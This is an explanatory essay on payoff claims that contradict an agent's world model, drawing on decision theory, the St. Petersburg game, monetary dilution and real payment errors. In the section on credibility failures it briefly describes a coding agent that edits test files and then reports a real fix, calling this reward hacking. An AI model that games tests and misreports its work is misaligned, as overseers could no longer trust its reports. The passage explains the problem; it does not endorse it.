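# Payoff claims that contradict an agent's own world model

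## What a payoff claim is and three ways it can fail

A payoff claim is a statement that an action leads to an outcome with a stated value. Job offers, bets and advertisements contain such claims, and an agent can also make its own when it predicts what an action will bring. Some payoff claims contradict what the agent already believes about how the world works. Decision theorists, economists and AI researchers have each encountered such contradictions, usually independently.

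An extreme example of a payoff claim is a stranger promising an agent a million trillion dollars for a small favour, such as a week of watering plants. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at about $126 trillion, so the stranger is offering roughly 7,900 years of everything the world produces. This offer is easy to reject, but it is harder to say exactly what is wrong with it, because it has several faults, and less extreme offers can have some of them without the others.

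### Agents, utilities and planners

An agent is anything that weighs options and acts, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its world model is its representation of how the world is and how each action would change it. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where such numbers can come from. If a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and values Bangkok the same as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, but the relative distances between the utilities are fixed.

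Expected utility weights the utility of each outcome by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

On the standard theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the stranger offers $50 and the agent sees an 80 per cent chance of payment. If $50 has a utility of 10 and the watering costs 2, accepting comes to 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and declining comes to 0, so the agent should accept. For the original offer of a million trillion dollars, the agent enters a utility of 10,000 and cuts the chance of payment to one in a thousand. Accepting then comes to 0.001 × 10,000 − 2 = 8. The arithmetic is correct, yet the absurd offer scores higher than the sensible one. The one-in-a-thousand probability is open to dispute, but the utility of 10,000 is at least as suspect.

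A program that chooses in this way needs a planner, the part that searches for actions by predicting their results in the world model. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that runs its world model forward to look for favourable sequences of actions without performing them. Many such programs learn from reward, a number that the environment emits at each step and that the agent tries to maximise over the long run. When nobody can write the reward as a formula, developers often train a reward model, which scores outcomes or answers in place of a human judge. A planner's predictions and a reward model's scores are both payoff claims, even though no person states them.

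This problem matters for machines because a planner chooses the action with the largest predicted payoff. A person can dismiss the stranger, but a planner without a built-in check will follow one wildly inflated prediction over any number of realistic ones. The more actions it searches, the more chances it has of finding such a prediction.

A capable AI agent probably has beliefs against which a payoff claim can be checked. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an agent acquires its world model in training. The same paper states a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep their regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, small across a wide range of changes to their environment. Such an agent's behaviour determines an approximate causal model of whatever in the environment bears on its utility, and the model is exact if the regret is zero. *General agents contain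 world models* (2025) reaches a similar result, that a sufficiently capable agent has learned a model that can predict how its environment evolves.

None of this makes the model reliable about payments nobody has ever made. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that no agent has access to the true rules by which the universe changes, so agents must compute the effects of their actions from models that are bound to be imperfect.

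### Feasibility, valuation and credibility

Taken literally, the offer is for a million trillion existing dollars. There are not that many, so no course of events in the agent's world model leads from the watered plants to the payment. This is a feasibility failure, meaning that the claimed outcome cannot occur according to the world model. The claim fails even if the stranger sincerely believes it.

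Banks can produce such claims by accident. In *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, Lake (2025) reports that Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it 90 minutes after the posting. If the balance is treated as a payoff claim, the claimed payoff was about 540 times the bank's market value. A Citigroup spokesperson said the bank could not have made a payment of that size.

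An AI system that optimises software might report that its new program completes a job of 10^15 arithmetic operations in a tenth of a second, on a chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. The chip needs at least one second to do that many operations, so the program cannot have completed the job in a tenth of a second.

Now suppose the stranger has access to the computers of a central bank, which can create a balance of any size. The payment can now go through. But the supply of goods hasn't grown, so once the agent starts to spend the new dollars, prices rise until the sum buys a tiny fraction of what the stated amount suggests. The offer now has a valuation failure, meaning that the outcome can occur but would not be worth the claimed amount.

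Valuation failures can occur without money or large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing drinks for the weekend who enjoys lemonade more on hot days than on cold ones. "I drink lemonade this weekend" has no single value for this person, because its value depends on the weather. If a friend promises lemonade on Saturday and states its value as if the day will be hot, but Saturday is freezing, the payoff claim is false even if the friend delivers the lemonade.

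A machine version occurred on October 15, 2025. Paxos issues PYUSD, PayPal's stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. Bloomberg's *Paxos Mistakenly Issues $300 Trillion of PayPal Stablecoin* (2025) reported that Paxos created 300 trillion of the tokens by mistake and destroyed them minutes later. American Banker's *Paxos mints, burns $300 trillion in PayPal stablecoin error* put the amount at more than double the world's total economic output in 2024.

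The tokens did exist and were visible on a public ledger, so feasibility was not the problem. As Wharton's *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* explains, Paxos normally creates tokens when a customer deposits dollars and destroys them when the customer withdraws the dollars. No deposits backed these tokens, so a lending program that counted each one as a dollar of collateral would have relied on dollars that were not there. ForkLog (2025) reported that Aave, an automated lending service, suspended operations with the stablecoin as a precaution.

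The last kind of failure is a credibility failure, in which the outcome is possible and valuable but something other than the claim's truth better explains why it was made. Suppose the agent cannot rule out that a stranger has wealth on the promised scale, and that the wealth would keep its value on delivery. The promise may still be empty, because it is easy to make and anyone who wants their plants watered for free has a reason to make it. Say that one stranger in a million could pay, would pay and always says so, while one in a hundred of the others makes the same promise without meaning it. Among a hundred million strangers, 100 make the promise sincerely and about a million make it emptily, so the agent should give it about a one in ten thousand chance of being kept.

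Smaller promises often fail this way. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for a wallet anyway and promises to return the next day with double its contents. People do own that much money, and the victim could spend it. But a man who has just tried to rob someone would make the same promise whether or not he meant to come back.

The machine equivalent might be a coding agent that reports fixing a bug and passing all the tests. The report could be true, but if the agent's log includes edits to the test files, those edits explain the passing tests better than a real fix does. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward score without achieving the result the score is meant to measure.

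A single claim can fail in more than one way. The $81 trillion balance fails on feasibility, and a typing error also explains it far better than a customer's sudden fortune would. Distinguishing the kinds of failure is still useful, because evidence that resolves one may do nothing about another. A reference from a trusted friend makes the stranger more credible, but it doesn't increase the amount of money or goods in the world.

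Some AI systems already make part of this separation. In *EvoBelief* (2026), a language model predicts the result of each action an agent drafts and must give the draft two labels. The first marks the action as feasible, blocked or unknown. The second marks whether the action advances the goal, leaves it alone or conflicts with it, or whether the effect is unknown. A draft can therefore be marked as blocked even though it would advance the goal, whereas a single score would combine the two facts. The instructions also forbid the model to use any score or reward in reaching its verdict. Neither label shows whether the prediction is credible, so that needs a separate test.

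### The whole world against the label

Behind the valuation failure lies a more general principle: an agent should evaluate the whole world in which the promise comes true, not the label on the prize. Let C stand for the proposition that the stranger pays as promised. The agent then has two quantities that it could enter in its calculation:

U(world given C) against U(label)

Under the principle, the agent should use the first. The earlier arithmetic used the second, because its figure of 10,000 for "a million trillion dollars" came from a world where dollars are scarce.

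The philosopher Richard Jeffrey supplied a formula for the first quantity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the desirability of a proposition depends on the different ways in which it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true:

Des(C) = Σ Des(way i) × P(way i | C)

Here is the sum for the stranger's offer, with invented numbers.

| How the stranger comes to pay | Probability given C | Utility | Product |
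|---|---|---|---|
| A bank creates the money, prices soar, and the agent's savings lose their value | 0.95 | −50 | −47.5 |
| A new currency has replaced the dollar, and the old ones are scrap | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| The stranger commands real goods on that scale | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 |

The total is −37.5. On these numbers the agent should refuse even if it is certain that the stranger will pay, and even if the plants water themselves. But the result is fragile. If the third row had a probability of about 0.5%, the total would be zero, and at 1% the offer would be well worth accepting. The principle determines which question the agent asks, but the answer still depends on the world model, and a model that assigns slightly too much probability to miracles will produce a value close to the label.

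Jeffrey's theory treats feasibility failures differently, because it ranks only propositions to which the agent gives a probability above zero. If the agent is certain that nobody can pay a million trillion dollars, there is no world in which to evaluate the payment. The payment therefore has no desirability, and any number the agent assigns to it, including zero, is made up.

This is largely expected utility done properly. In the formal model of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), for instance, the agent picks the action that maximises probability-weighted utility over all the "world lines" that may follow, so utility attaches to entire courses of events. Computing the value of a whole world is hard, so somebody may substitute a label such as a price, a score or a balance. The label works well as long as the rest of the world stays roughly as it was when the label acquired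 its meaning, but a payment of 7,900 years' output would change the rest of the world.

### Diminishing utility, disbelief and small probabilities

Economists have long held that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, but this diminishing marginal utility does not settle the case of the stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's proposal that utility follows the logarithm of the amount, so every doubling adds the same utility. Going from $2 to $4 counts for as much as going from $512 to $1,024. An agent with $100,000 is about 23 doublings away from a trillion dollars and about 43 away from a million trillion, so the larger prize is still much better. Other curves flatten out towards a limit. On those, the last few hundred thousand trillion dollars add almost no utility, but they never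 reduce it. All these curves depend only on the amount of money and hold fixed what a dollar buys, which is what changes in the table.

Plain disbelief of the speaker works on a different term of the sum. The expected utility of accepting is

P(C) × U(world given C) + P(not C) × U(world given not C)

and a sceptic lowers P(C). Bostrom's victim, whom he names Pascal, does so by instinct. He allows a chance of perhaps one in a thousand that the mugger will bring him 100 livres, then rates the chance of 20,000 livres much lower, and adds that he doubts the mugger has that much money. (The last remark is about feasibility; the rest is about character.) The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a systematic version for promises and threats that concern vast numbers of people. As the LessWrong entry *Pascal's Mugging* reports it, the agent should cut the prior probability of such a claim roughly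 in proportion to the number of people whose fate supposedly rests on its decision.

If the stranger brings enough evidence to raise P(C) close to 1, such as a notary, a letter from the central bank and a working demonstration, an agent whose only defence was doubt has to accept. An agent that evaluates the world given C still calculates a value of −37.5, because the evidence changes only how likely C is.

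Another policy is to ignore small probabilities, treating any chance below some threshold, perhaps one in a million, as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* divides the mugger's puzzle into a flaw in how the agent forms its beliefs and a separate problem about events of low probability and high payoff. A threshold addresses only the second. It also rejects some sound claims and accepts some flawed ones when it replaces a check on the promised world. A ticket in an honest lottery may have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a $50 million jackpot. The organisers have the money, and the winner can spend it at today's prices. The ticket may be a poor buy, but the claim on it has none of the three failures, and the threshold still rejects it. The stranger with the notary makes a flawed claim that easily clears the same threshold.

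## Why a huge sum of money is not worth its face value

The stranger's offer has an older relative in gambling. In a letter of 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of what philosophers now call the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n flips, the player wins 2^n dollars. Heads on the first flip pays $2, heads on the second pays $4, and a run of ten flips pays $1,024. A run of exactly n flips has a probability of 1/2^n, so every possible run adds one dollar to the expected prize:

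(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

An agent that maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite fee to play once. That seems absurd, because three games in four pay $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ian Hacking's guess that few people would pay even $25. Prizes larger than any fortune in history account for all but a few dozen dollars of the infinite expectation, and the oldest objection to the game is that nobody could pay those prizes.

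### Jeffrey's objection

Richard Jeffrey, who devised the desirability formula applied to the stranger's offer, made this objection in *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He wrote that anyone who offers the game is a liar who is "pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". Alexis Fontaine had already pointed out in 1754 that any backer has finite resources, and in 1777 the naturalist Buffon calculated that 29 rounds would exhaust the money in the Kingdom of France.

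The game consists of payoff claims, one for each length of run, and only the claims about long runs are infeasible. A large casino might be able to pay the $33.6 million due after 25 flips, but no casino has the $1.1 trillion due after 40. If the casino voids every game that goes beyond 25 flips, the expected prize is exactly $25.

A government doesn't face this limit, because it can print the prize. Jeffrey imagined the Treasury handing the winner "a crisp new billion billion dollar bill", the same sum as the stranger's million trillion. He argued that the resulting inflation would make the game's expected utility finite. The claim then fails on valuation instead of feasibility, as it did when the stranger had access to a central bank's computers.

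*In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, by the philosopher Hájek, quotes two claims from the same passage by Jeffrey. The first is that extra dollars would add less and less desirability. The second, which is stronger, is that the desirability of the prizes would have a finite upper bound. Logarithmic utility, for instance, grows ever more slowly but has no upper bound, so a game with steeper prizes can still have infinite expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a schedule that pays $100 for one flip, $10,000 for two, $100 million for three, and so on, squaring the prize each time. The logarithm of the prize doubles with each flip while the probability halves, so the expected utility is infinite. If the desirability of the prizes has an upper bound, no schedule can make the expected utility infinite.

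### What the printed money buys

A standard identity from monetary economics makes it possible to work out which of Jeffrey's claims inflation supports:

M × V = P × Y

Here M is the money stock, V is its velocity (how many times a year the average dollar buys newly produced goods), P is the price level and Y is real output. The left side is the money people spend in a year and the right side is the price of what they buy with it. Suppose that a central bank creates a sum X and gives it all to one person, while V and Y stay the same. The money stock becomes M + X, so prices rise by a factor of (M + X)/M. The real value of the prize, meaning what it buys as opposed to the number printed on it, is then

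R = X × M/(M + X)

measured in dollars at the old prices.

Printing X dollars for a prize, when M dollars already exist, reduces what each dollar buys to M/(M + X) of what it bought before. As X grows, this fraction tends to zero, so a single dollar becomes nearly worthless, and so do everybody else's savings. But the total value of the prize tends to M in the old dollars, because the recipient ends up with nearly all the money and therefore nearly all the purchasing power that the original M dollars had.

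The American money stock on the M2 measure, which counts cash, bank deposits and small investors' money-market funds, is a little over $22 trillion. Taking it as $22 trillion, a payment of a million trillion dollars cuts the value of each dollar to about two thousandths of a cent. The recipient can still buy what $21.9995 trillion used to buy. Everybody else's $22 trillion now buys what $484 million used to buy, and an ordinary saver's $100,000 buys what $2.20 used to buy. Because the payment produces no new goods, it only transfers purchasing power from every other holder of dollars to the recipient.

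So inflation alone can't justify refusing the stranger. In the table of invented numbers that totaled −37.5, the row in which a bank creates the money had a utility of −50 because the agent's savings lose their value. They do, but the agent also receives $22 trillion of purchasing power. For the utility to be negative, the agent must also believe something else, such as that people would stop accepting dollars, or that the government would cancel the payment and punish the recipient.

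Dilution matters even less to an agent with logarithmic utility. Someone with $100,000 would need 43 doublings to reach the stated prize, and dilution reduces that to about 28. The prize loses 99.998 per cent of its stated value but only about a third of the utility the agent would have calculated from that value.

M is better read as an upper limit on the prize's real value than as a forecast of it. At the current velocity of about 1.4, the American money stock turns over in eight or nine months, so the recipient could collect the full $22 trillion only by buying almost everything the country produces in that time. Farmers and shopkeepers would need some of those goods themselves, and would soon ask for something other than dollars. There is also a smaller error in the other direction, because a recipient who spends a moderate prize before prices have adjusted buys at the old prices and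 so gets more than R.

### The price of the game

The formula gives a price for the St. Petersburg game with a government behind it. Each prize of 2^n dollars buys 2^n × M/(M + 2^n), and the factor 2^n cancels against the probability:

Expected real value = Σ M/(M + 2^n)

When the prize is far below M, each term is almost exactly 1. The term is one half when the prize equals M, and beyond that each term is roughly half the one before.

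| Flips | Prize at face value | What it buys at old prices | Contribution to the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,024 | $1,024 | $1.00 |
| 30 | $1.07 billion | $1.07 billion | $1.00 |
| 40 | $1.10 trillion | $1.05 trillion | $0.95 |
| 44 | $17.6 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $0.56 |
| 50 | $1,126 trillion | $21.6 trillion | $0.02 |
| 60 | $1.15 million trillion | $22.0 trillion | $0.00002 |

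The terms fall short of 1 before the crossover by almost exactly as much as they exceed 0 after it, so the sum comes to log2(M) − 1/2. With a money stock M of $22 trillion, log2(M) is 44.3 and the game is worth about $44. Doubling the money stock adds only one dollar to the game's value, so the exact figure hardly matters.

The result is nearly the same if the bank cannot print money. If it held all $22 trillion and paid out everything whenever it owed more than that, the game would be worth about $45. The steeper schedule, whose expected utility is infinite even when utility is logarithmic, also has a finite value once no prize can buy more than $22 trillion of goods. If utility is the logarithm of what the prize buys, the fair fee for that game is about $47,000.

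So the upper bound Jeffrey asserted holds, at least for what money can buy in an economy with fixed output. But it does not explain why people balk at $25, since a risk-neutral player who trusted the Treasury would pay up to $44. Possible reasons include the diminishing utility of money and that people picture an ordinary casino, which might pay out $33 million but not much more.

### If everybody is paid, or nobody wants the currency

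The derivation gives the whole new sum to one person. Suppose instead that an agent already holds m dollars and receives a share s of the new money, with the rest going to other people. Its holdings now buy (m + sX) × M/(M + X) at the old prices, and subtracting the original m gives

Gain = X × (sM − m)/(M + X)

The agent gains only if its share of the new money is larger than its share of the old. If the central bank multiplies every balance by the same factor, the two shares are equal and nobody gains, however large the factor is.

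Equal payments work differently. If each of 340 million Americans receives $1 million, the money stock rises from $22 trillion to $362 trillion and each new million buys what about $61,000 bought before. A person who had no money is $61,000 better off. A person who had $200,000 in the bank ends up with $1.2 million, which buys what $73,000 used to buy. A promise to "make everyone a millionaire" is therefore feasible and even attractive to people without savings, though the word "millionaire" has lost most of its meaning by the time the promise comes true. (Debts complicate the picture, because a fixed mortgage shrinks along with the savings.)

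The other assumption to relax is that people go on wanting to hold the currency. In hyperinflations they don't. The economist Phillip Cagan studied seven of them in 1956, counting a hyperinflation as beginning when prices rise by more than 50 per cent in a month. He found that the quantity of real purchasing power people keep in money falls exponentially as they expect faster inflation. If k is the fraction they still hold, his model amounts to

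k = e^(−αE)

where E is expected inflation per month and α measures how strongly people react. With an illustrative α of 5, expected inflation of 20 per cent a month leaves 37 per cent of normal holdings, and expected inflation of 100 per cent leaves less than one per cent.

For the recipient of a giant prize, the ceiling falls from M to kM. The total can therefore become small, which dilution alone never achieves. But k has to be tiny before the recipient is worse off than at the start. Someone who began with $100,000 loses overall only if the purchasing power of all dollars together falls below $100,000, or one part in 220 million of its former level. No hyperinflation in Cagan's study came close to that while the currency was still in use. A government can cause a fall that large in a day by replacing the currency. When Hungary introduced the forint in 1946, a billion billion of the old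 pengő would have exchanged for a few trillionths of one forint.

Cagan's E is the rate of inflation people expect. If everybody believes that a giant issue of money is the last, E returns to nearly zero once prices have jumped, and people have little reason to get rid of the money they hold. But a government that has just printed a billion billion dollars to settle a bet on a coin may find it hard to convince anyone that it won't print more.

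### Replies to Jeffrey

The older of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's two entries on the game rejects Jeffrey's word "liar". A person might offer the game without realising that a long run would bankrupt them, or might knowingly take that risk. When someone loses a bet and can't pay, people conclude that they made a bet they couldn't cover, not that there was no bet. This is right, but it doesn't make the game worth more. A sincere promise of $1.1 trillion from a casino with $33 million in prize money is still worth at most $33 million to the winner.

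The same entry raises a more serious objection. Jeffrey presented his argument as a resolution of the paradox, but the paradox concerns a game that by definition pays 2^n dollars for every n. People may be unwilling to pay much for such an offer because nobody would believe it, but that doesn't explain what the theory recommends to someone who really is playing. An agent deciding how much to pay a casino or a Treasury can use the $44 figure, but limits on the money supply are irrelevant to whether expected utility theory can cope with an infinite expectation.

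The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tries to repair the game. It argues that the bank doesn't need to hold the money beforehand, because any actual prize is finite and the bank can raise the money after the coin has landed. To reassure a doubtful player, a central bank can issue a blank cheque that cannot bounce. The game's designers could allow for the resulting inflation when they set the prizes.

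The last suggestion works only up to a point, and the dilution formula shows where it stops. To deliver goods worth R at the old prices, the central bank has to print

X = R × M/(M − R)

For a run of 44 flips, the winner is due $17.6 trillion in real terms, which the bank can provide by printing about $88 trillion. For a run of 45 flips, the winner is due $35.2 trillion, which is more than M, so the bank cannot provide it however many dollars it prints. A game that compensates its winners for inflation is therefore worth about $45, barely more than one that doesn't. Restoring the infinite expectation requires a prize other than money. The entry goes on to discuss prizes stated directly in utility, which inflation does not affect but which raise other problems.

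Hájek focuses on the probabilities instead. Suppose an agent gives the offer only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being genuine. A trillionth of infinity is still infinity, so the agent should still pay any price. Setting the chance to exactly zero would avoid this but require absolute certainty about a matter of fact, which Jeffrey's own theory of knowledge ruled out. Hájek reconstructs Jeffrey's view as a joint constraint, under which an agent may give the game a positive probability only if it does not value the prizes so highly that the expectation becomes infinite. He admits that this looks odd, since what someone may believe about a coin should not depend on the prizes offered.

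Dilution avoids the oddity because it changes only the value of the prizes and leaves the coin's probabilities alone. But the result applies only to economies with finite output. If an agent assigns even a one-in-a-trillion probability to a world where a winner could have unlimited real goods, and it values those goods without limit, its expectation is infinite again, regardless of inflation in the other worlds.

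### Cash in Kenyan villages

The formula assumes that output stays fixed when the new money arrives. A large experiment shows that this assumption can fail badly. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied 653 villages in rural western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households between 2014 and 2017. A lottery decided which villages received money and which clusters of villages received a lot of it. In the peak year, the transfers exceeded 15 per cent of local GDP in the treated villages.

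The researchers collected more than 320,000 price quotes for 70 products and found average inflation of 0.1 per cent. Even in the months with the heaviest transfers, the estimated effect was below one per cent. An economist who treated each area as a closed economy with fixed output would have predicted price rises of about 15 per cent.

Production rose, while prices barely changed. Businesses' revenues went up by 65 per cent in villages that received transfers and by 48 per cent in those that did not. Households that received nothing were spending 13 per cent more a year and a half after the programme began, mostly because they earned more in wages. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred led the local economy to produce about $2.50 of additional output. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.39, and the true value could be below $1. The estimate for prices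 is much more precise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for average inflation has an upper limit of 0.22 per cent.

Spare capacity is the explanation the researchers find plausible, though they call it speculative. The typical shop or workshop in the area has one worker, its owner, and the average business outside farming sees 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for grain can serve more customers without raising prices. If output rises from Y to Y′, the real value of the new money becomes

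R = X × M/(M + X) × Y′/Y

and when output grows in the same proportion as money, there is no dilution at all. An agent that rejected the promise of $1,000 per household because "that much cash will only push up prices" would have been wrong here by a wide margin.

The result has limits, which also follow from the formula. The transfers amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of Kenya's GDP and came from donors outside the area, so the experiment did not test what happens when a government prints money equal to 15 per cent of national output. Traders could also bring in goods at prices set elsewhere, although Egger and colleagues estimate that at least four fifths of the extra spending went on things produced locally. Price effects were somewhat larger in the more isolated markets. They also cite a less reassuring result from the Philippines, where a programme raised the prices of protein-rich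 foods by 5 to 7 per cent. Spare capacity is also limited. A mill can perhaps double its output, but it cannot multiply it by 45,000, which is roughly the increase that a million trillion dollars would require of the American economy.

### Bitcoins that Bithumb did not have

On February 6, 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb set out to give small cash prizes to 249 winners of a promotion. The prizes came to about 620,000 won in total, or a little over $400, according to Financial News (2026). An employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, and the winners' accounts showed 620,000 bitcoins. The Standard's *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users*, a Reuters report, valued them at about $44 billion. (It also gave the number of affected customers as 695, where later accounts have 249.)

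Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* reports that Bithumb held 175 bitcoins of its own and 42,619 belonging to customers the previous autumn. The credits came to more than 14 times that total. Bithumb could credit coins it didn't have because an exchange records trades in its own database and moves actual coins only when customers withdraw them.

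Each winner reportedly received at least 2,000 bitcoins. The exchange could have paid out 2,000 by taking them from other customers, but it could have done this for at most 21 winners. A check of the total against the exchange's reserves would have rejected all the credits, even though each of the smaller ones would have passed on its own.

The market price was just as poor a guide to what the balances were worth. Within 35 minutes, before Bithumb froze the accounts, 86 users had sold 1,788 of the coins. These sales, 0.3 per cent of the mistaken credits, pushed the price on the exchange down by 17 per cent to 81.1 million won. The price then recovered to 104.5 million. The South Korean Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026) confirms the sharp drop and the official inspections that followed.

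The price fell because the sellers had used up the buyers who happened to be on one exchange that evening. The world's supply of bitcoin had not changed, and the price recovered once the selling stopped, whereas dilution by real new money would have lasted. This matters when valuing a large holding, because a patient seller can reduce the effect of a shortage of buyers but not of an excess of money.

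The mistake still had real value for a few people. By 4:30 the next morning, Bithumb had not recovered the equivalent of 125 bitcoins, worth about 13 billion won, and sellers had moved some of this to their own accounts. People who acted before anyone noticed could turn a false balance into money, so a payoff claim that is false for the group as a whole may be true for those who collect first. Bithumb promised to cover the losses of customers who had sold at the depressed prices, and Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, puts the eventual payments at about 2.5 billion won.

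Samsung Securities had made the same kind of error in 2018, according to Asia Business Daily. An employee entered a dividend of 1,000 shares instead of 1,000 won, which credited staff with 2.8 billion shares that did not exist. Some employees sold theirs, and the share price plunged.

### Tokens that nobody spent

Paxos mistakenly issued 300 trillion PYUSD tokens, but they existed for half an hour at most, according to The Block's *Paxos mistakenly mints $300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum, citing tech error* (2025), which may limit their use as a test of dilution. ForkLog's *Paxos Accidentally Mints 300 Trillion PYUSD* (2025) reports that Paxos then issued 300 million, presumably the intended amount.

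Only a few billion PYUSD existed before the error. If the new tokens had diluted the old ones as the formula describes, each token would have fallen from one dollar to a small fraction of a cent. CryptoHead's *$300 Trillion Worth of PayPal USD Briefly Minted Due to Internal Error* (2025) reports a dip of about 0.5 per cent. CryptoHead is a minor outlet and gives no trading data, but nothing suggests that the price collapsed.

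The formula did not apply, for two reasons. First, its M and X stand for money that people spend, and these tokens never left the issuer. Money in an account raises prices only when someone spends it or others expect that someone will. Second, PYUSD gets its value from Paxos's promise to redeem each token for a dollar. As long as holders believed that Paxos would destroy the surplus and keep redeeming their tokens, they had no reason to sell at a discount. If the 300 trillion had reached a customer who asked for dollars, Paxos could not have paid, because it held deposits for only a few billion.

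### A metal asteroid

Money is unusual because adding more of it creates no new goods. The asteroid Psyche is an example of a giant payoff made of something useful. Press reports often value it at $10 quintillion, ten times the stranger's offer. The figure comes from Lindy Elkins-Tanton, the leader of NASA's mission to the asteroid, who estimated as a thought experiment what its iron would fetch on Earth. It equals the asteroid's mass, about 23 million billion tonnes, times a little over $400 a tonne.

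That price comes from a world that makes just under 2 billion tonnes of steel a year, and at that rate Psyche would last about 12 million years. Nobody would pay today's price for iron that might be used 10 million years from now, so most of the quoted value comes from counting sales that will never happen.

World steel output sells for something like $1 trillion a year. Suppose the asteroid's owner took over that whole market forever, at current prices and with no mining or transport costs. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that income would be worth $20 trillion today. This is a rough ceiling on the asteroid's value, and the quoted figure is 500,000 times higher.

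If the owner tried to sell faster, the total might even shrink. When demand for a metal is inelastic, buyers want only slightly more of it at a much lower price. If each doubling of the supply cuts the price to a quarter, it also halves the owner's revenue. The total then heads towards zero as supply grows, whereas the total for printed dollars levels off at M.

Nearly free iron would benefit the rest of the world by making buildings, ships and machines cheaper, though this benefit would not appear in the owner's accounts. A payoff claim about Psyche therefore has to specify whose payoff it is. Also, no one has a way to bring the metal back, and estimates based on the asteroid's density now suggest that it is partly rock. NASA's spacecraft is due to arrive in 2029.

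### When it is safe to treat prices as fixed

For nearly every payoff claim that an agent will meet, face value is close enough to real value. By the dilution formula, face value overstates real value by the fraction X/M. With an American money stock of $22 trillion, the error stays below one per cent for any newly created sum under $220 billion. For a $50 million jackpot paid in new money, it would be about 0.0002 per cent, but lotteries pay winners with existing money, so this error does not arise.

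The ratio is useful only if M describes the market where the recipient will spend or sell. An agent that looks only at the size of the sum will get both of the following cases wrong. The coins sold on Bithumb were a negligible part of the world's bitcoin but still moved the price by 17 per cent, because the price depended on the number of buyers on one exchange in one half-hour. In Kenya, a payment that was huge by local standards left prices almost unchanged because shops and mills could produce more.

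Prices can't be assumed to stay fixed when a payment is comparable to everything the market normally handles and supply can't expand to meet it. The same is true when many people receive a windfall at once, even if each payment is small. A promise of $10,000 to one person is worth $10,000, but the same promise to every American comes to $3.4 trillion. If the government prints that money while the economy is already at full capacity, prices rise by about 15 per cent and each payment buys what roughly $8,700 bought before.

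## Payments that fall due when money has changed its value

Suppose a contract pays $10,000 if the dollar collapses. The seller may have the money ready, and the sum is too small to cause inflation, unlike the giant prizes of the St. Petersburg game. But the collapse that triggers the payment also reduces its value, so the $10,000 might buy only a bag of rice.

Decision theorists describe such cases with state-dependent utility, which means that the utility of the same item differs with the state of the world in which the agent receives it. A state is a full description of what the agent does not control and what would follow from each of its actions. If U(x, s) is the utility of item x in state s, then

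EU(action) = Σ P(s) × U(what the action yields in s, s)

Like the lemonade drinker's utility for lemonade in the first section, almost everyone's utility for dollars is state-dependent, because a dollar is useful only for what it buys. Pricing the contract with today's utility for $10,000 is therefore a valuation failure, even if the probability is accurate.

### Three exchange rates

Bets are a traditional way to measure beliefs. If someone is indifferent between winning $1 on rain and winning $1 on no rain, an observer concludes that they give rain a probability of one half. In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used a two-currency example to show that this conclusion depends on assuming $1 is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains.

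An agent does not know whether a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. It is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays $1 in a different one of these states. A bookmaker who works in dollars, and assumes that a dollar is equally useful in every state, infers that the agent assigns each state a probability of 1/3.

A bookmaker in Tokyo offers the same agent bets in yen. Since $1 is 100 yen in one state and 150 in another, the agent must be indifferent between winning 100 yen in the 100-yen state, 125 yen in the 125-yen state and 150 yen in the 150-yen state. The Tokyo bookmaker assumes that a yen is equally useful in every state. The agent wants a bigger prize before it will back the 150-yen state, so it apparently finds that state less likely:

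100 × P(100) = 125 × P(125) = 150 × P(150)

The three probabilities must add up to 1, which gives 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

| State | Probability inferred from dollar bets | Probability inferred from yen bets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 = 100 yen | 1/3 (33.3%) | 15/37 (40.5%) |
| $1 = 125 yen | 1/3 (33.3%) | 12/37 (32.4%) |
| $1 = 150 yen | 1/3 (33.3%) | 10/37 (27.0%) |

Both bookmakers can predict every bet the agent will accept, in dollars or yen. They disagree only about which currency is equally useful in every state, and they can't settle that by offering the agent more bets in either one.

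The general result is more drastic. Take any other probability Q that has the same null states as P, meaning the states with a probability of zero. Then rescale the utilities:

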